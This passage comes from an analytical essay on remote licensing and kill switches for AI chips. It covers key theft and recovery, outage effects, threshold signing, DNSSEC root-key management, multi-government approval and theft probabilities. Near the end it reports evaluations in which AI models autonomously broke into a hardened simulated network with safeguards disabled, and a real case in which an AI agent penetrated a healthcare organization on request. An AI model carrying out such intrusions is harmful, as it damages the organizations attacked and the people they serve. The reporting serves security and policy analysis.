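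Huizenga's text would let Commerce require a report whenever a security check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. These reports would help expose false entries in the registry, but only if they were stored separately from it, since an intruder could otherwise alter both.

### What the regulator can recover after a theft

A regulator whose license-signing key has been stolen can recover more if the chips store the matching public key in firmware rather than in wiring. Suppose there are a million chips and smugglers have 10,000 of them.

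If the public key is in the firmware, the chip maker can replace it through an update, which the owners of the other 990,000 chips have to install before their current licenses run out. If someone later steals one of those chips, licenses forged with the old key won't work on it, as long as the chip can't be returned to the old firmware. The 10,000 smuggled chips remain outside the regulator's control.

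If the public key is in the wiring, all one million chips will accept forged licenses for as long as they work. Honest owners can continue as before, so they have little reason to replace their chips. Replacing all 990,000 of those chips at $30,000 each would cost $29.7 billion. It would prevent further losses but would not stop the chips already smuggled.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of the same expense if researchers find a flaw in chips' security features. Replacement would also take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that new security hardware would take about four years to become sufficiently widespread after chip makers developed it.

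An advantage of hardwiring the key is that a thief has only one key to target, whereas the firmware design has two signing keys and is only as safe as the less protected one.

The firmware design is therefore easier to break but cheaper to repair. However, the regulator gains nothing from being able to replace a key until someone discovers the theft, and Microsoft may have taken about two years to learn that it had lost a signing key.

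A chip could combine the two approaches by having a spare public key wired in and a fuse that switches to it, but smugglers would refuse to blow the fuse. The switch would also give attackers a new way to disable chips, because anyone who could trigger it falsely would make a chip reject the regulator's current licenses. The regulator would then have to start using the spare private key, and would have no further spare if someone stole it.

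### Failures without an attacker

Licensing systems also fail by accident. In August 2007, the servers Microsoft used to check whether copies of Windows were legitimate, part of its Windows Genuine Advantage program, began to reject genuine copies. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that staff had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers, which could not yet handle a new method of encrypting product keys.

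Staff undid the change and restored activation in less than half an hour. They assumed that this had also fixed validation, the periodic check on copies already in use, and they lacked the monitoring to see that it had not. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that the failure lasted nearly 20 hours and affected fewer than 12,000 computers. Those computers lost some features, including optional updates and part of their protection against malware, until their owners validated them again.

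Microsoft had designed the check so that every computer would pass if the servers went down, but it had not prepared for servers that were running and returned wrong results. One commenter on the post asked why the company had not disconnected the servers, since every computer would then have passed. Another, a software consultant in Germany, wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his license key.

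A chip regulator couldn't approve every chip when its server was unreachable, because a smuggler could then get approval by unplugging the network cable. But expiring licenses give some protection that the Windows system lacked. A mistaken refusal does not cancel the license already in the chip, so the regulator has until that license expires to correct the mistake.

Oculus Rift virtual reality headsets stopped working on March 7, 2018, because the company had not renewed a certificate that vouched for part of their software. Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018) quotes a company statement that the expired certificate also blocked the usual way of sending updates. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018), Oculus released a repair about 20 hours after acknowledging the problem and offered affected users $15 in store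 credit.

A chip licensing scheme would also have certificates to renew, and the Oculus case is a reason to keep the update mechanism separate from anything it may need to repair. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip checks its firmware before it looks for a license, so a chip without a license should still be able to accept an update. But if the chip maker's certificate had expired, the update might fail too.

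Some Rift owners got their headsets working by setting their computers' clocks back. This would not extend a license in Petrie's scheme, because the chip counts clock cycles or operations instead of reading the date.

### How long an outage takes to stop chips

Suppose each license lasts L days, and each chip gets a new one when the old one has m days left. The new license replaces those m days rather than adding to them. If the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread, then at any moment the time left on their licenses is spread evenly between m and L days.

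Now suppose the server is down for D days. Every chip whose license had less than D days left at the start will halt before the server returns. If D is between m and L, their share is:

share of chips halted = (D − m) / (L − m)

With 30-day licenses, renewal at 10 days left and a 15-day outage, the share is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 25 percent. Nothing stops for the first 10 days. Then 5 percent of the chips halt each day, and by day 15 a million chips would have lost 625,000 days of work between them. At $2 an hour, that would be worth $30 million. An outage shorter than m days stops nobody, and one longer than L days stops everyone. (If the new license were added to the days left on the old one, the range would be 10 to 40 days and the share would fall to about 17 percent.)

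A longer license makes an outage less harmful but gives smugglers more time. A chip diverted to an unapproved user keeps running until its license expires, which also takes between m and L days.

| License life | Renewed with | Halted by a 3-day outage | Halted by a 15-day outage | Time a diverted chip keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 days left | 20% | 100% | 2 to 7 days |
| 30 days | 10 days left | None | 25% | 10 to 30 days |
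| 90 days | 30 days left | None | None | 30 to 90 days |

If smugglers diverted 10,000 chips at once, the chips would run for an average of 4.5 days on the weekly licenses and 60 days on the 90-day ones. Sixty days might be enough to train a model. Smugglers who timed the diversion for just after renewal would get the full 90 days, and any stockpiled licenses would add to that.

The Windows and Oculus failures each lasted about a day. Even with weekly licenses and a two-day margin, chips that were already running would have kept working through a failure that long. Longer licenses mainly protect against deliberate attacks, whose length is harder to predict because the attacker may return, as the Viasat attackers did.

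Renewing licenses earlier would also reduce the effect of an outage. If chips with 30-day licenses renewed with 20 days left instead of 10, a 15-day outage would stop none of them. A diverted chip would run for 25 days on average instead of 20, but still no more than 30. The server would have to issue twice as many licenses, because each chip would renew every 10 days instead of every 20.

The formula leaves out restarts, but a chip in either of Petrie's designs loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If 1 percent of chips restarted each day and had no spare licenses, about 14 percent would restart at least once in 15 days. Including chips whose licenses expired, just over 35 percent would have halted by the end of the outage, instead of 25 percent. Spare licenses would prevent the additional halts under the firmware design, but not under the off-switch design.

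In 2025, Representative Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. If chips checked their licenses only at startup, a 15-day outage would halt only the 14 percent of chips that restarted during that time. But a smuggler could keep a chip running indefinitely by never switching it off.

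## Dividing and protecting the keys

A regulator could divide its license-signing key among several holders, so that a thief would have to break into more than one place. Petrie recommends this for his off-switch design. Clipper's designers also divided each key, but the police had to rejoin the two parts to use it, and anyone who controlled the machine that joined them could copy the whole key. In threshold signing, the holders produce a signature together without rejoining their parts.

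### How threshold signing works

In the toy RSA example, the private key was 7, the public key was (33, 3) and the correct signature on the message 4 was 16. Suppose Anna holds the number 3 and Ben holds 4, which add up to 7. They would sign the message like this:

1. The regulator sends the message, 4, to both of them.
2. Anna checks that she approves of it, raises 4 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 31.
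3. Ben checks it too, raises 4 to the 4th power and returns the remainder, 25.
4. The regulator multiplies 31 by 25, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 16.

The result is the same signature that the whole key would have made, because 4<sup>3</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 4<sup>7</sup>. A chip can check it in the usual way and needs no new circuits. (Real parts are very long random numbers, so Anna can't guess Ben's.)

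This is a 2-of-2 scheme, and if Ben loses his part, nobody can sign. A 2-of-3 scheme allows for one loss. It can use a straight line whose height at zero is the private key, say 7, and which rises by 2 at each step. Anna, Ben and Carla get the line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 11 and 13. Any two of them can work out the line, and therefore the key. Anna and Ben, for example, could calculate 2 × 9 − 11 = 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can start at any height. A 3-of-5 scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

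To sign, Anna and Ben keep their numbers secret and apply them to the message. Anna's 9 gives 25 and Ben's 11 gives 4. The regulator then squares Anna's result and divides by Ben's, which matches doubling 9 and subtracting 11, and again gets 16. (The division works on remainders: 25 × 25 and 16 × 4 both leave 31 when divided by 33.)

If one computer creates the key and then divides it, that computer briefly holds the whole key, as Clipper's programming workstation did. The holders can avoid this with distributed key generation, in which each holder contributes random numbers and they jointly calculate their parts and the public key.

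An ECDSA key, the kind used in Petrie's main design, is harder to divide than an RSA key because each ECDSA signature also uses a secret random number. The holders usually have to exchange several messages per signature, which would be demanding at 23,000 licenses a second. Petrie's example of a quorum is a multisignature, in which each holder signs separately with a different key. This is simpler for the holders, but each chip would have to store several public keys and check several signatures.

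Dividing and protecting the keys does not help if the holders approve whatever they receive. Clipper's two escrow agents would both have released their key components in response to the same false certification, and five license signers who rely on one chip registry would all accept the same false entry. Each signer needs its own evidence about which chips to approve, and software would have to check it to keep up with the rate at which licenses are issued.

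### The chance of theft and the chance of lockout

Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing its part to a thief in a given year, and these thefts are independent. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a thief can get exactly two parts in three ways, with a total chance of 3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95, or 0.71 percent. Adding the 0.01 percent chance of getting all three gives about 0.7 percent. In general, if each holder's chance is p, the chance that a thief gets at least t of n parts is:

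P = Σ<sub>k=t…n</sub> C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. The same formula gives the chance of lockout, which happens when at least n − t + 1 holders are unavailable and too few remain to sign. The table also assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable. Its last column adds a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that exposes every holder's part at once.

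| Scheme | Theft | Lockout | Theft, including a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 1.00% |

Replacing a single key holder with a 2-of-2 scheme makes theft much less likely but almost doubles the risk of lockout. That would be a bad choice for chips with a hardwired public key, since permanently losing one part would eventually stop all the chips from working. A 3-of-5 scheme reduces both risks about fortyfold compared with a single holder.

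About nine tenths of the remaining theft risk in the 3-of-5 scheme comes from the shared flaw. Adding four more holders would reduce the total risk only from 1.11 to 1.00 percent, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to about 0.6 percent. The 1 percent chance of a shared flaw is an assumption, but such flaws do occur. In 2017, researchers found that a key-generation program from the chip maker Infineon had produced RSA keys that outsiders could break using the public key alone. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

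Using different equipment helps only if no single product protects enough key parts to sign. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three holders with the same model of hardware security module could all lose their parts to one flaw. The five holders would need at least three models, with no more than two holders using the same one. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar precaution inside the chip's security system. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could exploit a backdoor in its own processor, but any fault that made the outputs differ would also lock the device.

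A thief can also collect parts over several years. If the holders in a 3-of-5 scheme kept the same parts for five years, each would have a 23 percent chance of losing its part, and the thief would have an 8 percent chance of getting three. The holders can prevent this by replacing their parts every year without changing the key. In the toy example, they would choose a new line that still starts at 7 but rises by 5, which would change Anna's part from 9 to 12 and Ben's from 11 to 17. A thief who combined Anna's old 9 with Ben's new 17 would get 2 × 9 − 17 = 1 instead of the key, 7. With yearly replacement, the five-year risk would fall to about 0.6 percent, before counting shared flaws. The public key stays the same, so this works even for chips that have it in their wiring.

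### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up these names for users, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers detect false answers. The signatures form a chain that starts from one root key, and resolvers around the world store its public half. ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its IANA service.

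The people and organizations involved have separate roles, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out:

- Seven crypto officers control the credentials that activate the hardware security modules. At least three must take part.
- Seven recovery key share holders have parts of the key that encrypts the backups. Five parts are enough to rebuild it.
- IANA's staff run the secure sites and the ceremonies.
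- Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, uses a separate key for everyday signing.

The officers and share holders must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its operating company or Verisign.

At a key ceremony, the officers take their smartcards from safe deposit boxes and insert them into the module one at a time. The staff compare a digest of Verisign's request with the digest Verisign sent, and the module then signs the keys that Verisign will use over the coming months. Enough officers must stay while the module is active. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes, so the protection comes from controlling access to the cards.

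Each of these modules contains the whole root key. The officers' cards unlock a module but don't contain parts of the root key, so someone who could extract the key from one module would not need the officers. IANA therefore requires modules that meet demanding US government standards for resisting physical attack. The key may leave a module only in encrypted form, for distribution or backup. Each site gets two backup copies in sealed, numbered bags. If the staff lose track of a bag during delivery, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

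IANA can also do without the officers in an emergency. Each of the root key's signatures is valid for at most 21 days, so a long series of missed ceremonies would stop resolvers from verifying names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets the staff drill open the safe deposit boxes if the officers cannot attend in time. The staff must film the event and sign statements about it. If neither secure site is available, they can create a temporary key elsewhere. These exceptions protect against lockout, but they make the three-officer rule depend partly on the staff's honesty. A chip regulator would want a similar exception because its licenses would also expire, but a dishonest official might be able to invent an emergency to use it.

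The root key has a strong safety record. IANA (2026) announced a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, and nobody has reported a theft. The audits check whether staff followed their procedures. Staff can do this more easily when they hold only a few ceremonies a year, so the audits are weaker evidence about the safety of a licensing server that signs thousands of messages a second.

A regulator could still keep its root key offline in this way and use it once a month to certify a new license-signing key for the server. If a thief stole the server's key, the regulator could certify another without replacing the root key. But a chip would have to detect that the old certificate had expired, and Petrie's chips count clock cycles or operations and don't track dates. A smuggled chip could therefore go on accepting licenses signed with the stolen key. The more elaborate FlexHEG design,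 described below, would include a clock.

### How long a root key takes to change

ICANN planned to replace the first root key in October 2017. It postponed the change after unexpected data from resolvers, according to *Root Zone KSK Roll*, and carried it out on October 11, 2018. ICANN then planned to replace the key every three years, but the second key stayed in use for eight. ICANN blames the delay on a change of hardware security modules and on the pandemic, which for a time forced the officers to attend ceremonies remotely.

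The change of modules also led IANA to abandon a replacement key it had generated in April 2023, because the old modules had reached the end of their life, according to slides published by NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group. Having independent officers could not protect against this shared dependence on the modules. IANA generated another key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and started signing with it on October 11, 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It plans to revoke the old key in January 2027 and remove it in March.

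APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains why replacing the root key takes so long. No higher key exists to sign a new root key, so the current one must sign it. Resolvers that update automatically must see the new key for at least 30 days before they trust it, and other resolvers depend on software updates or their operators. ICANN now intends to publish each new key about two years before it is needed. If the current key had to be retired early, most resolvers would already trust its replacement.

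Before the October change, nobody could measure precisely how many resolvers were ready. ICANN found that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys had accepted the new one. APNIC tested users' connections through online advertisements. Among users whose resolvers check signatures, it initially found that fewer than 20 percent had a resolver that trusted the new key. APNIC considered this result improbable and found several sources of error in the test. The change itself is better evidence, because most of those users would have been unable to look up names if APNIC's first figure had been right. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, although some systems reportedly had problems.

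Old keys are also hard to remove. In March 2025, about 0.5 percent of reporting resolvers still trusted the first root key, six years after it was revoked.

The current root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key. ICANN has proposed moving to a different signature algorithm. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes 12 public responses, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns.

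### Separate keys and public logs

Separate license-signing keys for each batch of chips limit what one theft exposes, but they also give thieves more keys to steal. Suppose a million chips are divided into 100 equal batches, and each batch's key has an independent 5 percent chance of theft. Thieves would then have a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one key, and on average they would get five, covering 50,000 chips. A single key for all the chips, with the same 5 percent chance of theft, would also expose an average of 50,000, but its theft would expose all million at once. If the regulator keeps all 100 keys in the same module, one break-in could expose them all, and dividing the chips into batches would add very little protection.

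Giving each batch of chips its own key helps more if each buyer gets a mixture of batches. A smuggler with one stolen key and 10,000 chips spread evenly over 100 batches could run only about 100 of the chips. Aarne and Petrie recommend distributing devices at random for a related reason, to stop an attacker from buying a whole batch that was sabotaged in the factory. A smuggler could still collect chips from the batch that matches the stolen key on the resale market.

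A public log of licenses would make secret misuse of a key harder. Website certificates already work like this. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, and the main browsers reject certificates that come without a log's signed receipt. A licensing log could work in four steps:

1. The regulator signs a license and sends a digest of it to the log.
2. The log's operator adds the digest to a list that only grows, and returns a signed receipt.
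3. The chip accepts the license only if both the regulator's signature and the receipt are valid.
4. Outsiders compare the number of entries with the number of licenses that the regulator says it has approved.

A thief with the license-signing key would then have to publish every forgery or steal the log's key too. Without the third step, the log would list only the licenses that the regulator chose to submit. The chip would have to check a second signature, and the log's operator could stop chips by refusing to issue receipts. The log's storage needs would be manageable. Weekly licenses for a million chips would add about 143,000 entries a day. The off-switch design's two billion daily licenses would add 64 gigabytes a day at 32 bytes each, though one entry could cover many licenses.

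A complete log could also help governments check on each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a license is proof that it was issued, but it is harder to prove that no license was issued. If a government could prove that no license had been issued for a missing chip, it would show that the chip was not running, even if inspectors never found it.

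### Approval by several governments

The holders of a divided key share political power as well as the job of protecting the key. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) argue in *Resourced Authority* that whoever holds the license-signing key is the governing authority, so the choice of holders is a basic question of trust rather than a technical detail.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a 2025 proposal to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. This processor could enforce rules and require licenses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a license might need signatures from any one of a set of governments, a majority of them, or all of them.

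These options distribute power differently. If any one of five governments can license a chip, all five must refuse to stop it, which protects owners from a hostile government. But any of the five could also license smuggled chips, and a thief would need only one key. If each key had a 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be 23 percent. If all five must sign, a thief would need all five keys, which is very unlikely, but any one government can stop the chip. The earlier lockout figures are too optimistic here because they assume that holders become unavailable by accident, while a government may refuse on purpose when refusing gives it the most leverage.

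For changes to the rules themselves, Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Every approver would have to sign each firmware update, and the factory would install their public keys in the second processor. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, to stop owners from staying on old rules. If the approvers could not agree on the next update, every device would lock when the current one expired.

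An approver could exploit this deadline to demand concessions. The most dangerous case is an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign the next update, while continuing to use its own.

Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current update without agreeing on a new one. If one signature were enough for an extension, no single approver could shut the system down. But an approver could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. Requiring a majority would make this harder, but with three approvers, two could still threaten the third by refusing to extend.

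They suggest several additional protections:

- Chips could report which firmware they are running and refuse to go back to an older version. An approver could still claim that some of its chips were lost.
- Each approver's signing key could be inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.
- Chips without a current update could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that allow small or preapproved computations. Nobody could reliably fix a mistake in those rules later.

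The governments could also vote on changes, with k of n votes needed to pass one. A state would need n − k + 1 votes for a veto, or 4 if changes took 7 of 10 votes. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on a veto in practice, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that slowed down one state's chips. They also mention that some people might welcome a veto over the whole industry, since AI development would then need the consent of every major state.

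In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari rates the joint approval of training runs by several parties as speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness, and writes that "No prototype exists". The open questions include who would sign, how the keys would be managed, what happens when a signer doesn't answer, and how much delay the approvals would add. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how several jurisdictions could share the power to disable chips. Threshold signing itself is more mature, and companies already use it to protect cryptocurrency, but the institutions and chips that would rely on it are missing.

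### The firmware-signing key

In Petrie's firmware design, a thief with the firmware-signing key could remove the licensing check even if the license-signing key were divided.

Suppose the license-signing key and the firmware-signing key each have an independent 5 percent chance of theft. The chance of losing at least one is 9.75 percent. Dividing the license-signing key among five holders, any three of whom can sign, reduces that chance to 5.1 percent if each holder's share also has an independent 5 percent chance of theft. Even if nobody could steal the license-signing key, the chance would still be 5 percent because the firmware-signing key could be stolen.

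Even if five governments shared the license-signing key, one of them with legal power over the chip maker might be able to order it to sign firmware that ignores the group's decisions. The other four would have to rely on the company's word or an inspection of the firmware.

The chip maker could also divide its own key. Existing chips would not need changes, because a threshold signature passes the same check as an ordinary one. The company could give parts to the regulator or to other governments, so that it could no longer release firmware alone. But it has already held the whole key and could not prove that it had destroyed every copy.

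New chips could avoid this by requiring approval from several parties from the start, as FlexHEG would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with the necessary hardware built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. In Petrie's off-switch design, forged firmware can't unlock a chip, so dividing the license-signing key would give much better protection against unauthorized use.

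## How likely a compromise is, and how much a mandate would add

The 5 percent annual chance of theft used above to compare ways of dividing a key is an assumption. Measuring the actual rate would require knowing how many well-guarded signing keys have existed and how many of them have been stolen, and nobody knows either number.

### What the known thefts leave out

The public record includes only thefts that somebody discovered. Microsoft may have lost its consumer signing key in 2021, and it discovered the theft in 2023 because a customer had paid for extra logs. Suppose the record showed one theft per 1,000 key-years (for example, 100 keys each used for ten years). If victims discovered only one theft in five, the true rate would be one per 200 key-years, or 0.5 percent per key per year.

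The number of keys that nobody has stolen is also unknown. Companies sometimes have to admit a theft, but they have no reason to publish how many signing keys they hold or how long they have kept them safe. A list of famous thefts therefore makes keys look easier to steal than they are, but it also omits undiscovered thefts, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to say which error is larger.

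Most of the known cases also involve keys with ordinary protection. The certificate stolen from Realtek was one the company used to sign drivers, and Clevo accidentally included its keys in a public download. Neither company guarded those keys the way a careful regulator would guard a root key.

The internet's root key is one of the few keys with both strong protection and a public history, and nobody has reported a theft since it came into use in 2010. But sixteen years without a reported theft only makes an annual chance of theft above 17 percent unlikely, because even at 17 percent, thieves would fail sixteen years in a row about one time in twenty. A hundred similar keys with equally clean histories would lower that limit to about 0.2 percent, provided their owners would have noticed a theft.

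### The chance over several keys and several years

If a key has a chance p of being stolen in any one year, its chance of surviving that year is 1 − p. For k keys to survive T years, this has to happen kT times, so the chance that thieves get at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>kT</sup>

If a key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, it has a 9.6 percent chance of being stolen within ten years. With ten such keys, the chance that at least one is stolen in that time is 63 percent. The table shows how much these figures change with the assumed annual rate.

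| Assumed annual chance for each key | One key, over ten years | At least one of ten keys | All ten keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | About 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | About 1 in 16 billion |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | About 1 in 9,000 |

The 63 percent chance that at least one of the ten keys is compromised within ten years is alarming if each key can unlock every chip. If each key instead covers a tenth of a million chips, the expected loss over ten years is about 96,000 chips, the same as if one key covered them all. But a single key has a 9.6 percent chance of exposing every chip, while there is almost no chance that all ten separate keys would be compromised.

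The figures for losing all ten keys again assume independent thefts. A shared flaw with a 0.1 percent chance of appearing each year would raise the risk of total loss to about 1 percent over ten years.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. For someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent, the chance of losing at least one of ten keys is the average of the two results in the table, about 54 percent. Using the midpoint, 2.55 percent, gives 92 percent, which is too high because if the true rate is low, it is low for all ten keys together.

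The formula also assumes that p stays the same every year. Suppose a key has a 0.1 percent chance of theft in its first year and the chance doubles every year after that. The total risk is 3 percent after five years and 72 percent after ten. These figures are illustrative, but a rising risk matters for a key built into a chip's wiring, because the designers have to anticipate what attackers will be able to do a decade later.

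### Money, insiders and exposure

Governments can spend far more on stealing a key than criminals can. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a very secure AI company should be able to resist an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion.

A license-signing key could be worth an operation on that scale. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. If those chips had needed licenses, a thief spending $1 billion on a key to unlock them would have spent 14 to 20 percent of their value.

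The number of insiders matters too. Suppose 50 employees could each copy a key alone, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The regulator then has about a 5 percent chance of losing the key that year. If copying it takes two people, and each employee's chance of being corrupt is independent of the others', the chance of having at least two corrupt employees that year is 0.12 percent. In practice, requiring two people would reduce the risk by less than this, because a foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee can ask for an introduction to another.

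Thiergart and colleagues recommend a two-person rule of this kind for critical operations, along with five levels of vetting and closer monitoring of the people with the most access. They leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A regulator could use government security clearances, but a chip maker that holds the firmware-signing key might not be able to.

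A key is also more exposed when its owner uses it more often. If staff activate a key for two hours a month, an intruder who needs it to be active has 24 hours a year to act. A key on a licensing server that runs continuously is active for 8,760 hours a year, 365 times as long. The risk would not rise by the same factor, since a thief could also attack a key in storage. But a server that answers requests over the internet cannot sit on a network with no outside connections, which is one of the strongest protections in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

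### AI-assisted attackers

Attackers' tools improved sharply in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened, simulated company network without human help. The fictional company does sensitive research, and its network had separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI had not planted a way in.

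Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no password for any of the three areas. It had to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

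The conditions favored the attackers in several ways, which Zorz (2026) listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge.
- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and also a Windows feature that protects stored passwords.
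- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

A regulator with security staff on duty would have had more than 15 hours to notice a median run. But real networks, unlike this one, usually contain old equipment and careless users. AISI also thought that a larger budget or a human expert guiding the model could produce better results.

An administrator's password would not reveal a license-signing key inside a hardware security module, but DigiNotar's intruder got valid signatures just by controlling the servers connected to its module. The AISI result is therefore most worrying for an online licensing server and matters little for a root key that staff keep offline.

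Other tests show what the models still can't do. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite". Breaking into a well-designed security module might well count as an "Elite" challenge.

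Those limits may not last. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI test, on a small and weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. AISI also tracks the length, in human expert time, of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. This makes a constant p hard to defend, though it doesn't mean that the chance of a key theft also grows sixfold.

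The attacks defenders are seeing have been much less advanced. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one case described by the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker simply gave an agent the name of a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked it to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

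The NCSC's assessment and the AISI result are compatible because the NCSC was describing attackers who often use cheap, freely downloadable models against organizations with neglected defenses, while AISI tested the strongest models against a careful design. A regulator that followed good practice could expect to stop the attackers the NCSC had seen so far, but not a government with a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards on it. After the AISI test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

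Safeguards on commercial models give only temporary protection, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent advances.

AI agents are also good at finding keys that people have left exposed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's warning that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". If a licensing scheme contained a mistake like the test keys in PKfail, an attacker or an auditor would probably find it much sooner.

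Defenders can use the same tools. A regulator could spend $100,000 on about 600 runs like AISI's against a copy of its own network and fix whatever the agents found. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough.

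### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that a mandate would make chips less secure. It says a kill switch defeats the purpose of "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single flaw can shut down a system, because the switch can stop the chip even if every other safeguard works. Nvidia adds that a switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that the owner could not remove. It argues that nobody should build such a flaw on purpose, given that companies and governments hurried to eliminate Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in ordinary processors.

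The post cites Clipper as proof that built-in access creates central weaknesses and destroys trust. The history supports the claim about trust. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that European and Asian companies responded to Clipper by selling alternatives that they advertised as private. But Clipper provides almost no evidence about how often thieves succeed. Nobody is known to have stolen its escrowed keys, and few people used the chip, so thieves had little reason to try.

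Nvidia also had a commercial reason to write the post. In July 2025, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, and it needed to reassure Chinese customers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why the post doesn't distinguish between a chip that obeys a shutdown order and one that needs a license.

Nvidia has since moved away from part of its position. The post defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as an acceptable alternative to hardware controls, but in November 2026 the company made its own software compulsory for certain cloud companies abroad, though that software is for tracking chips, which is very different from stopping them.

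### The risk that already exists

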